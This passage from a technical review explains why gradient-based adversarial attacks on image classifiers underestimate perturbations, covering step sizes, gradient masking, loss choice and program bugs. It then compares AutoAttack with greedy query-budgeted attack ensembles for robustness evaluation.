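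The AttackBench website still covered only the original attacks in September 2025. Cinà, Rony and Pintor warned on the site that some attack programs return incorrect results, and that these errors may have inflated published robustness figures.

The benchmark's software has changed more than its scores. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, reimplemented the framework as a Python package that makes it easier to run an attack and analyse the results. By June 2026, the package included SuperDeepFool, which was not among the original 20 attacks, but the documentation gave no score for it. The documentation's list of attacks also lacked σ-zero and VFGA, so users have to add them to reproduce the ℓ0 ranking.

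Scionis and colleagues computed the same kind of score in 2026, but for established attacks and against their own pool. No attack first published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on the AttackBench models. Designers of a new attack can calculate one themselves. To claim an improvement over DDN or APGD, they should compare the distances image by image, because a gain of a point or two in the average could come from one model.

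## Why gradient-based attacks stop short

An attack may return a larger perturbation than necessary because of its step sizes, the shape of the loss, the model's gradients or a bug in its code. The cause matters because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Extra random starts, for example, help avoid local optima but use up queries.

### Steps that are too short, too long or too few

The simplest gradient step changes the input by α · g, where g is the gradient of the loss and α is a constant. The step's length therefore depends on the length of g, which varies greatly between models. Suppose α is 0.01. If g has length 0.001, 1,000 steps cover at most 0.01. If g has length 100, the first step has length 1 and may go far past the decision boundary. Normalising the gradient solves this problem. In FMN, Pintor and colleagues divide g by its ℓ2 length, so every step has length α before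 the projection. PGD for ℓ∞ keeps only the signs of g.

A constant step length also limits how close the attack can get to the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 0.20 and every step has length 0.03. The attack then alternates between 0.18, where it fails, and 0.21, where it succeeds, so its gap stays at 5%. With steps a quarter as long, it could move from 0.21 to 0.2025 and reduce the gap to 1.25%. Many attacks therefore shorten their steps during the run. FMN uses a schedule called cosine annealing, where k is the current step and K the total number of steps:

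αₖ = α_end + ½ (α_start − α_end)(1 + cos(πk/K))

If α_end is close to zero, the step is at 85% of its starting length after a quarter of the run, 50% after half and 15% after three quarters. FMN also uses this schedule for the fraction by which it changes ε.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks in AttackBench normalise the gradient, and that no first-placed attack uses a fixed step size. But the attacks also differ in their losses, starting points and code, so this pattern doesn't show how much either feature contributes. FGSM and BIM are also exceptions to it. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and ranks near the bottom, while BIM, which normally has a fixed step size, scores 98.0 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one point more than APGD.

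Croce and Hein came closest to a controlled test of step size by comparing APGD with PGD at the same number of steps. APGD had a small lead with cross-entropy, and it also led with the difference of logits (by 1.0 points) and their scale-free ratio (by 1.9 points), even though the best fixed-step version of PGD used the same momentum. But APGD also returns to its best point whenever it shortens its step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step size. Croce and Hein also measured accuracy at fixed perturbation sizes rather than the smallest perturbation each attack found.

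Running PGD for longer does not make up for a poor step-size rule. With every constant step size that Croce and Hein tried, PGD still reached a lower loss than APGD after 1,000 steps.

*σ-zero* (2024) reports an ablation that tests what each component of its attack contributes. Normalising the gradient made the attack converge faster, and the adaptive projection reduced the number of changed features. *HO-FMN* would allow a similar test, because it makes FMN's loss, optimiser and step schedule interchangeable.

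The sign of an unfinished search is a loss that is still improving at the end. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this and five other warning signs into automatic checks. For unfinished searches, they record the lowest loss found up to each step and calculate

D = (improvement in the last 10 steps) / (improvement over the whole run)

If the best loss falls from 5 to 1 during the run and was 1.2 ten steps before the end, then D, the share of the total decrease that came in those last ten steps, is 0.2/4 = 5%. A value of 1% or more triggers the indicator, and the remedy is more steps or a different step size. But a low D doesn't prove that the search succeeded, because the loss also stays flat if the attack is stuck or its gradient is zero.

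### Local optima

For a fixed-budget attack, a different measure shows whether the gradient still points to a better input within the budget. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, define it for an attack that raises the loss ℓ. With x₀ as the original input, x as the current one and g as the gradient of ℓ at x, the measure for an ℓ∞ budget of ε is

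c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, g⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The first term is the largest value this product can take within the budget, which the attack reaches by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its gradient. The second term is the product's value at the current perturbation. The difference, c, is how much more the loss could increase if the gradient stayed the same throughout the permitted region.

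Take ε = 0.1, g = (2, −1, 0.5) and a current perturbation of (0.1, −0.04, 0):

- ε‖g‖₁ = 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35
- ⟨x − x₀, g⟩ = 0.2 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.24
- c = 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11

The first coordinate is already at its limit. The second can still move by 0.06, which would add 0.06 to the loss, and the third can move by 0.1, which would add 0.05. If the attack moved to (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the gradient stayed the same, c would be zero.

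The formula leaves out the requirement that every input value stay between 0 and 1. A pixel already at 1 can't become brighter, but the formula may include a contribution from it as if it could. An evaluator can correct this by multiplying the absolute gradient for each input value by the distance that value can still move, then adding the results.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They ran PGD for ten steps and divided the resulting images into 20 groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. The network was less accurate on groups with lower values, so a low c indicated a stronger attack. A high c means the search has not converged, and the remedies are the same as for a high D.

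*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later used the measure to look for rugged loss surfaces. For a one-dimensional input, the paper shows that if PGD has taken enough steps to reach the limit but c is still above zero, its steps can't all have pointed in the same direction.

Whether c = 0 proves that the attack has found the highest possible loss depends on the shape of ℓ. If ℓ is concave, meaning that it never rises above any of its tangents, then every permitted input z satisfies

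ℓ(z) ≤ ℓ(x) + ⟨z − x, g⟩ ≤ ℓ(x) + c(x)

No permitted input can then have a loss more than c above the current one, so c = 0 proves that the current input is a global maximum. Neural network losses are generally not concave, so the first inequality can fail. For example, suppose the input is a single number with a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is ℓ = δ² + 0.2δ. At δ = −1 the gradient is −1.8, so c = 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, but the loss is only 0.8, compared with 1.2 at δ = 1. If misclassification begins at a loss of 1, an attack that ends at δ = −1 fails even though δ = 1 gives an adversarial example.

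With small enough steps, gradient ascent ends at −1 from any starting point below −0.1. These starting points make up 45% of the permitted range, so one random start fails 45% of the time, while the chance that five all fail is only 2%. In a real network, successful starting points may be far rarer, and random steps hardly helped in the 2017 Reluplex experiments.

A minimum-norm attack can get stuck in the same way. The FMN paper by Pintor and colleagues describes a local optimum as an adversarial point on the boundary where the gradients of the loss and the norm point in opposite directions. Small moves along the boundary from there don't shorten the perturbation, but another part of the boundary may be closer to the original input.

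*Indicators of Attack Failure* describes a simple test for whether an attack is stuck, which is to run it with no limit on the perturbation size. The attack should then always succeed, because the set of all possible images includes some from every class. Pintor and colleagues ran this test on six published robust models, using APGD with two losses. Every run failed on at least two of ten images, so they consider all six robustness evaluations unreliable.

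That conclusion may be too strong. An attack that gets stuck without a perturbation limit may still work well at 8/255, and the test doesn't show that it missed an adversarial example there. On one of the six models, APGD failed on all ten images. But in AttackBench, APGD fooled a model with the same defence on every image in a search over a series of perturbation sizes. The way the attack runs without a limit may therefore have caused some of the failures.

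### Gradients that mislead the attack

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. In the simplest case, part of the model is not differentiable or the gradient calculation rounds to zero. Pintor and colleagues test for this case by checking whether the gradient has length zero or whether computing it causes an error. This check must come before the stationarity measure c, because a zero gradient makes c zero even if the attack has not moved.

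If the cause is a non-differentiable component, the attacker can keep it in the forward pass but treat its output as equal to its input in the backward pass. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

In other models the gradient exists but is too noisy to follow. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs survive, so the loss jumps. The AttackBench model with hidden gradients uses this defence. On that model, one version of APGD scores 95.8 in ℓ2, while DeepFool and FAB score about 1. On another model, however, FAB scores about 97.

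The way these attacks use the gradient could explain the difference. FAB and DeepFool use a linear approximation to estimate the distance to the boundary. If the loss is 1 and the local slope is 0.1, the estimated distance is 10, even if a sudden jump puts the boundary only 0.2 away. The attack then fools the model with a perturbation far larger than necessary. This fits the results, because both attacks fooled the model on over 90% of images despite their poor scores. APGD uses the gradient only for direction, and the budget limits the size of the perturbation.

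To detect noise, Pintor and colleagues measure the loss L₀ at the original input and the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. They then calculate

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1

The indicator is triggered when V is 10% or more. V averaged 41% on a k-winners-take-all network and 100% on a defence that randomly transforms each input, but at most about 3% on seven other models. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. However, the researchers chose the threshold using the same nine models they tested the indicators on, with ten images per model.

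The remedy for noise is to average the loss over many random changes to the input, a method called "expectation over transformation" (EoT). On the k-winners-take-all network, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 points, ran PGD for longer and kept its best result. These changes reduced robust accuracy to 9%, compared with 28% under the better of two versions of APGD. APGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 19 of the 100 test images.

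This result makes it more likely that the AttackBench reference for this defence is too high. APGD scores up to 95.8 there in ℓ∞, the norm Pintor and colleagues used, but it was far from the best possible attack on their network. The networks may differ, so this isn't proof. AttackBench couldn't have included the stronger attack, because a single step of it, averaging over 2,000 points, would exceed the benchmark's limit of 2,000 queries.

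Another sign of gradient masking is that a gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based ones. When this happens, the RobustBench leaderboard flags the evaluation as possibly flawed. Pintor and colleagues point out that the flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples is even harder without gradients.

Researchers sometimes avoid a difficult component by attacking a copy of the model without it, then testing the resulting images on the full model. Pintor and colleagues flag every image that fools the copy but not the full model. In one evaluation of a defence that uses JPEG compression, this happened on 78% of images. Researchers can fix this problem by attacking the whole model, using an approximate gradient for the difficult component.

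### The choice of loss

Using cross-entropy as the attack's loss can cause vanishing gradients even in a model with no special defence. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the probability p_y of the correct class approaches 1. With two classes and a difference of 10 between their logits, 1 − p_y is about 0.00005. With a difference of 200, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

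Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, but it can make the gradient vanish. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more successful. An evaluator can check for this problem by counting the zeros in the gradient, then repeating the attack with smaller logits.

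The difference of logits doesn't saturate like this, which is why FMN uses it. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by another difference:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. Logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, give a ratio of −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change it. This "difference of logits ratio" is the scale-free ratio in the APGD results above. Across Croce and Hein's models, the plain difference was up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better.

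The ratio can also fail. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with both losses on several defences, and these four show how much the choice can matter:

| Defence | Robust accuracy with cross-entropy | Robust accuracy with the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, which makes the softmax saturate | 99% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 35% | 28% |
| Detector that measures how the decision changes nearby | 3% | 68% |
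| Deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs | 2% | 20% |

Deep neural rejection produces nearly equal logits for unusual inputs, which makes the denominator of the ratio extremely small. The attack could not avoid rejection by the detector. No loss is best for every model, so it is practical to try at least two.

The choice of loss may explain a large difference in AttackBench's results. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scores 95.9 in ℓ2 and 97.0 in ℓ∞, while the designers' version scores 36.2 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues link this to the losses, since AdvLib uses the ratio by default and the designers' version used cross-entropy. But the programs differ in other ways, and on the undefended CIFAR-10 model the designers' version scored slightly higher in ℓ2, at 97.9 against 96.8. Running one program with both losses would show how much of the ImageNet difference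 comes from the loss.

### Faults in the program

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the designers' version of APGD scores 90.9 and the ART library's version scores about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a setting that makes ART use five random starts instead of one. If each start takes 100 steps with two queries per step, five starts use 1,000 queries at each perturbation size, so the search reaches the query limit after two sizes instead of ten. It starts at an ℓ1 size of 10, so it might test 10 and 5 but nothing smaller.

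Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack also use more queries than necessary because they compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, when one pass on their difference would be enough. Each step then takes one forward and two backward passes, so 2,000 queries allow only 666 steps instead of 1,000.

Other programs find an adversarial example and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks returned the last point of the search, even if it no longer fooled the model and an earlier one did. Their indicator for this fault triggered on 23% of images in the original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defence, which had reported a robust accuracy of 67%. If that share refers to all the test images, returning the best point would have reduced the figure to 44% without any change to the search.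 A wrapper that saves the best point, as in AttackBench, fixes the fault. They found it in particular versions, such as Foolbox 3.3.3 and ART 1.11.0, so users should check whether their version still has it.

Crashes are easier to notice. The original Brendel & Bethge program crashes if any image in a batch lacks a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's FMN can crash during its ℓ0 projection.

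### What the repairs did to published robustness figures

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then fixed the problems that the indicators had found. The table gives robust accuracy before and after:

| Defence | Original attack | Main problems found | Main repairs | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | no usable gradient | logits instead of softmax | 1% |
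| k-winners-take-all | 67% | noisy loss, discarded successes, unfinished search | averaging, best point kept, more steps | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | noisy loss, discarded successes, unfinished search | averaging, best point kept, more steps | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | unfinished search | 100 steps instead of 10 | 0% |
| Detector of nearby decision changes | 77% | unfinished search, stuck without a limit | normalised gradient, 100 steps instead of 50 | 1% |
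| JPEG compression | 74% | attack on an incomplete copy | approximate gradient, stronger objective | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | unfinished search, stuck without a limit | more steps, avoiding the rejection class | 3% |

Researchers already knew that all of these evaluations except the one of deep neural rejection were flawed, so the experiment mainly tested whether the indicators could detect known problems. The indicators detected problems for every defence, and none triggered on two sound evaluations, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Two sound cases are too few to estimate the indicators' false-alarm rate.

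Most of the repaired attacks combined several changes, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributed. The effect of a single change is clearest for the ensemble, where the only listed change was the number of steps. The figures are also accuracies at one perturbation size, so they don't give optimality gaps.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers, just as software can contain bugs after passing all its tests. On the k-winners-take-all network, two indicators still triggered after the repairs to the attack, so the network's true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

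### What to check when an attack scores low

The checks that take the least work come first, and they can reveal the cause of a low score without a new attack. After each repair, the evaluator should rerun the attack before starting the next check.

1. Compare the success rate with the model's ordinary error rate. If they are equal, the attack found nothing, so look for crashes or a problem with batches.
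2. Count the forward and backward passes per step, the random starts and the perturbation sizes tested. If the queries run out early, use fewer starts or a more efficient program.
3. Check whether the program discards earlier successes. If it does, save the smallest successful perturbation found during the run.
4. Measure the gradient and the noise in the loss on about ten images. If the gradient is zero, use the logits directly or replace the derivative of the component responsible. If the loss is noisy, average it over random changes to the input.
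5. Make sure that the attack covers the whole model, including any detector or preprocessing. If images fool a simplified copy but not the real model, attack the real model.
6. Look at the last ten steps. If the loss is still improving, add steps or change the step size. If the steps are tiny, normalise the gradient, and if the attack keeps crossing the boundary, shorten the steps as the run goes on.
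7. Try a second loss, such as the difference of logits or the ratio instead of cross-entropy.
8. Run the attack without a size limit on about ten images. If it gets stuck, or if different random starts give very different distances, use more starts and increase the query limit to pay for them.
9. If the score is still low, run an attack that uses the gradient differently on the same images. If it finds much smaller perturbations, the original attack probably doesn't suit this model.

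## Combining attacks to reduce the gap

An evaluator who runs several attacks on each image and keeps the smallest perturbation doesn't need to know in advance which attack will fail. In Marro and Lombardi's exact measurements, the seven attacks combined came much closer to the optimum than any one of them alone.

Combining attacks helps more when they fail on different images. Suppose two attacks each find the smallest perturbation on half of the images and one that is 20% too large on the other half, so both have an average gap of 10%. Combining them leaves the gap at 10% if they fail on the same half, but reduces it to zero if they fail on opposite halves.

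### AutoAttack

The usual combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy as the loss, in a single run
- APGD with a targeted version of the logit ratio, with one run for each of nine wrong classes
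- FAB in a targeted version, also with one run for each of nine wrong classes
- Square, a random search that uses the model's outputs but no gradients, with one run of 5,000 queries

Each gradient-based run has 100 steps, and the settings are the same for every model. The combined attack succeeds on an image if at least one of its component attacks does. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

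Croce and Hein chose targeted runs after comparing them with untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD on 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.5 points. The targeted version used nine runs and the untargeted version five, so the extra runs may explain part of the improvement.

They give two reasons for combining different kinds of attack. Any one attack may fail badly on some models, and attacks with similar success rates may fool different images. Both effects appear in their results, which give robust accuracy under each attack and under all four:

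| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra data | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training that also perturbs labels | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

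FAB didn't fool the k-winners-take-all model on any images, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Square, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients, did best on this model and on MNIST.

At a fixed perturbation size, the main benefit of combining attacks seems to be protection against the failure of any single one. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the four attacks together lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.03 percentage points compared with the best single attack, and by more than one point on only four models. But the best attack varied from model to model. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, always less than 12 points behind the best attack. The others fell behind by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

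Combining attacks can reduce distances more than these figures show, because a smaller perturbation changes the result at a single ε only if it brings an image's distance from above ε to below it.

The number of queries AutoAttack makes depends on the model because AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Scionis and colleagues measured averages of 192 to 6,691 queries per image across 13 models in ℓ∞. These averages are consistent with about 200 queries for an easily fooled image and 9,800 for one on which all four attacks fail. The evaluator can't choose a version that uses fewer queries or is more thorough, and each run gives only one point on the robustness curve.

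### Dividing a query budget

The opposite extreme is to run every available attack. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) defined a theoretical "Pareto Ensemble Attack", which returns the most damaging examples that any attack finds within each budget. It is optimal only relative to the attacks considered. Running many attacks also takes many queries. The ℓ∞ pool that Scionis and colleagues used in July 2026 has three attacks, one of them with two losses, and with targeted runs and restarts it requires 60 runs and up to 60,000 queries per image.

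Scionis and colleagues look for a much cheaper selection that comes close to the whole pool. The evaluator sets a total number of queries, and the method divides them among basic runs, restarts and targeted runs so that the average optimality score is as high as possible. There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so they use a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
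2. For each run, consider every higher level (100, 200 and so on, up to 1,000 queries) that fits within the total budget.
3. Calculate how much each change would raise the average score, and divide by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query, then repeat from step 2 until the budget is used up or no change helps.

For example, suppose that extending one run from 300 to 700 queries would raise the score by 0.04, and that starting another with 100 queries would raise it by 0.02. The gains per added query are 0.0001 and 0.0002, so the algorithm starts the new run, even though the extension would raise the score by more in total. It then recalculates every gain. If both changes improve some of the same images, the extension might now add only 0.03.

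The algorithm can calculate these gains without rerunning any attack, because Scionis and colleagues saved each run's distances every ten queries. But they first had to run the whole pool of attacks on every model used for construction, and the query budget doesn't include those runs.

They also added a new attack to the pool, APGDmin, which turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack so it can search for a small perturbation in one run instead of restarting at each of several sizes. APGDmin estimates the distance to the boundary from the loss and gradient, and uses this estimate as its first limit on the perturbation's size. It then shrinks or grows the limit much as FMN does, and changes the step size in proportion. At set points, it can halve the step size and return to its best adversarial example.

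### Why later additions gain less

The numerator of the optimality score is a sum of the amounts ε0 − min(d, ε0), one for each input. Call each amount the attack's saving on that input. An ensemble keeps the smallest distance, so its saving is the largest among its members:

score of ensemble = Σ (largest saving of any member) / Σ (ε0 − r)

The reference distance r and the limit ε0 come from the whole pool, so they don't change as the ensemble grows. Adding an attack raises the saving on an input only if it beats the best saving so far, and only by the difference. That best saving never falls as the ensemble grows, so the gain from adding a given attack never rises. This property, known as diminishing returns, still holds after summing over inputs and averaging over models.

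In the earlier four-input example, attack A has savings of 3, 2, 1 and 0, attack B has savings of 2, 3, 0 and 0, and the reference savings add up to 7. Adding B to an empty ensemble raises the score by 5/7, but adding it to an ensemble that already contains A raises the score by only 1/7, because B improves on A only for input 2.

Diminishing returns are the basis of a classic guarantee. If the task is to choose a fixed number of items of equal cost, and adding an item never lowers the total, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Soma and Yoshida (2015), in *Maximizing Monotone Submodular Functions over the Integer Lattice*, explain what happens when the choice is how much of each item to take. The real procedure departs from the textbook case in several ways:

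- **It extends runs in steps.** The simple guarantee then also requires each further step of a run to gain no more than the one before. A run that finds nothing in its first 100 queries but a lot in the next 100 breaks this condition. The algorithm reduces the harm by also considering a direct jump to 200.
- **Changes have different costs but share one limit.** Suppose 1,000 queries remain. A gain of 0.02 for 100 queries beats a gain of 0.15 for 1,000, but then the larger change no longer fits. For this kind of limit, Soma and Yoshida use partial enumeration, which tries many small starting selections and extends each one greedily.
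- **Some runs depend on others.** A restart can receive queries only if its basic run is active, and a targeted run can't receive more than the run against the next more likely class. The algorithm may therefore miss a useful restart because the basic run it depends on looks worthless.

Scionis and colleagues call their algorithm a heuristic and claim no such guarantee, but an earlier method, AutoAE, has one. AutoAE, which Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) present in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, also adds the attack with the largest gain per step, but it maximises the success rate at one perturbation size. It counts the full length of every added run, even if the ensemble already contains a shorter run of the same attack, and no run depends on another. Liu and colleagues could therefore prove that it reaches at least 63% of the best success rate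 possible with the number of steps it uses. In tests on 45 defences, AutoAE matched or beat the existing ensembles on all but one. Some improvements were tiny. For example, robust accuracy on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.58% to 66.53%.

The missing guarantee matters little for the ensembles Scionis and colleagues built. These ensembles average at least 0.971 on held-out models, and no ensemble from the pool can score above 1, so dividing the same queries differently could raise the average by at most 0.029.

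### Where the queries went

The table shows how the algorithm divided 12,000 queries in each norm:

| Norm | Basic runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs | Attack with the most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | σ-zero, 8,500 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | APGDmin, 9,000 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | PDGD, 6,100 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | APGDmin, 7,500 |

The algorithm used most of its queries for restarts and targeted runs rather than for a single long run of each attack. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it chose restarts almost exclusively, whereas AutoAttack relies on targeted runs. AutoAttack was built for a different purpose, which is to find adversarial examples at one perturbation size.

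DDN received no queries in ℓ2, although it shared first place in AttackBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for that norm. ALMA, whose average in that ranking was much lower, received 1,000 queries even in the smallest ensemble. An attack with a high score can add little to an ensemble, because other members may already find perturbations just as small on the same images.

### Results on held-out defences

Scionis and colleagues tested the method on 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 models to construct the ensembles and held out the other 13. The algorithm produced ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the previous one.

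The table gives mean scores on the held-out models, multiplied by 100. The means for AutoAttack and for 8,000 queries are calculated from the published scores of the individual models.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Models where 12,000 queries match or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.61 | 98.94 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.36 | 99.56 | 12 of 13 |
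| ℓ∞ | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.47 | 99.57 | 10 of 13 |

The first 4,000 extra queries raised the mean more than the next 4,000 did in every norm. The mean rose least in ℓ∞, and Scionis and colleagues suggest that attacks in this norm are already close to their limit because researchers have used it widely.

The comparison includes no ℓ0 version of AutoAttack. Under ℓ0, the 12,000-query ensemble scored between 98.1 and 99.8. Its lowest score was on a model trained specifically against ℓ0 attacks, where the 4,000-query ensemble scored only 92.5. A small query budget can therefore make an attack noticeably too weak for the kind of defence where strong testing matters most.

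Mean scores on the construction and held-out models differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of runs wasn't overfitted to the construction models. But the two sets were fairly similar, since nine of the 13 held-out models came from the same paper or model collection as a construction model. All 30 models also use adversarial training, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of defence.

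### What the scores mean for robust accuracy

The largest difference from AutoAttack was on an ImageNet model in ℓ2, where AutoAttack scored 93.67 and the 12,000-query ensemble 98.42. At the standard perturbation size of 3.0, the model's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. AutoAttack therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points, almost a quarter of the 20.3% figure.

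A similar difference in scores can correspond to a much smaller difference in robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size. On one CIFAR-10 model in ℓ2, the ensemble scored 99.80 and AutoAttack 96.61, but robust accuracy at size 0.5 was 65.3% under the ensemble and 65.7% under AutoAttack. The score covers the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, so most of the difference in scores for that model must come from other sizes.

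Across the held-out models, the results at the standard sizes were:

| Norm | Models where 12,000 queries match or beat AutoAttack | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower percentages are better for an attack, so AutoAttack stays slightly ahead in ℓ∞. The ensemble matched it on four ℓ∞ models and beat it on only one. Each model was tested on 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.2 points is two images. AutoAttack's largest lead was on an ImageNet model, where it reached 32.2% and the ensemble 33.1%.

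### How fair the comparison is

AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues approximated its curve by running it at ten perturbation sizes on each model and joining the results with straight lines. Nine of the sizes came from percentiles of the reference distances, and the tenth was the standard size. If the true curve drops quickly and then flattens between two sizes, the straight line lies above it and AutoAttack's score comes out too low. The score comes out too high if the curve bends the other way.

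This error could matter most in ℓ∞, where the mean scores differ by only 0.34 points. There the ensemble has the higher score on ten models but beats AutoAttack on only one at the standard size, where no interpolation is involved. The ensemble may be stronger at other sizes, or its higher scores may come from joining AutoAttack's points with straight lines. Researchers could test this by reducing the ensemble's curve to the same ten sizes, joining those points in the same way and measuring how much its score changes. In ℓ2 the ensemble's advantage is much more secure, because it also did at least as well as AutoAttack on every held-out model at the standard size.

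The choice of reference also favours the ensembles, because all their runs come from the pool that defines a perfect score. That pool leaves out FAB and Square, two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the reference is too high whenever either finds a smaller perturbation than every attack in the pool. Adding AutoAttack's successes to the reference could show that the ensembles are further from the best known result than their scores suggest. On the ImageNet model where the figures were 32.2% and 33.1%, AutoAttack succeeded on at least nine images where the 12,000-query ensemble failed, though the full pool may have succeeded on them too.

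The pool has no gradient-free attack, which is a more serious problem against defences that make gradients useless. In Croce and Hein's 2020 results, the gradient-free Square attack was the best single attack on eight of nine MNIST models and tied for best on the ninth. The 2026 test had no MNIST models and no defences designed to hide gradients, so it couldn't show how much the ensembles lose by leaving out gradient-free attacks. Scionis and colleagues reply that such attacks can be added to the pool once the definition of a query is broadened.

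Scionis and colleagues argue that the comparison at the standard size favours AutoAttack because it was built for use at one size, while they chose their runs to improve the whole curve. Their ensembles still match or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 combinations of held-out model and norm.

Whether AutoAttack or the ensemble needs fewer queries depends on whether the evaluator wants results at one perturbation size or a whole curve. At one size, AutoAttack used fewer than 12,000 queries per image on every model, and often fewer than 1,000 on models that were easy to fool. To produce a curve, it has to run again at every size. If the nine percentiles are evenly spaced, running AutoAttack at ten sizes would take tens of thousands of queries per image on a typical CIFAR-10 model, while the ensemble produces the whole curve with at most 12,000.

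The comparison with AutoAttack also doesn't isolate the effect of the greedy algorithm, because the two methods use different attacks. A useful baseline would split the same number of queries evenly among the pool's basic runs and a few restarts.

### When a small ensemble is enough

An evaluator who only wants to compare defences may not need the largest ensemble. Scionis and colleagues score each defence by dividing the area under its robustness curve by the area for a hypothetical model. For each image, this model is given the largest distance found on any defence. They ranked the defences separately for each of the four norms and two data sets, and six of these eight rankings were the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

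The choice of perturbation size made a much bigger difference. When defences were ranked by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in ℓ∞.

A small ensemble can also settle some comparisons early. More queries can only reduce the distances an ensemble has found, so they can only lower a defence's robustness curve. Suppose an established defence has a curve from 12,000 queries, and a new one already has a lower curve after 4,000 queries on the same images. The other 8,000 queries can't raise the new defence's curve, so the evaluator can reject it after a third of the queries.

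In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 model trained against three norms has a lower ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 queries than another model has after 12,000. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the first model's robust accuracy is 36.0% and the second's is 66.7%.

The rule works in only one direction, because a new defence whose curve is higher after 4,000 queries may still end up with the lower one. In that case the evaluator has to continue, but can resume the same runs because each larger ensemble contains the smaller one. If the curves cross, neither defence is better at every size, and comparing only the areas under them would hide this.

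Even a clear rejection of a model depends on the attacks used. Scionis and colleagues conclude from their example that the first model is less robust at every perturbation size. Strictly, the result shows that this model would also have the lower curve if both models received 12,000 queries from this ensemble. The established defence's curve is also an upper limit, so an attack outside the pool could lower that curve below the rejected model's.
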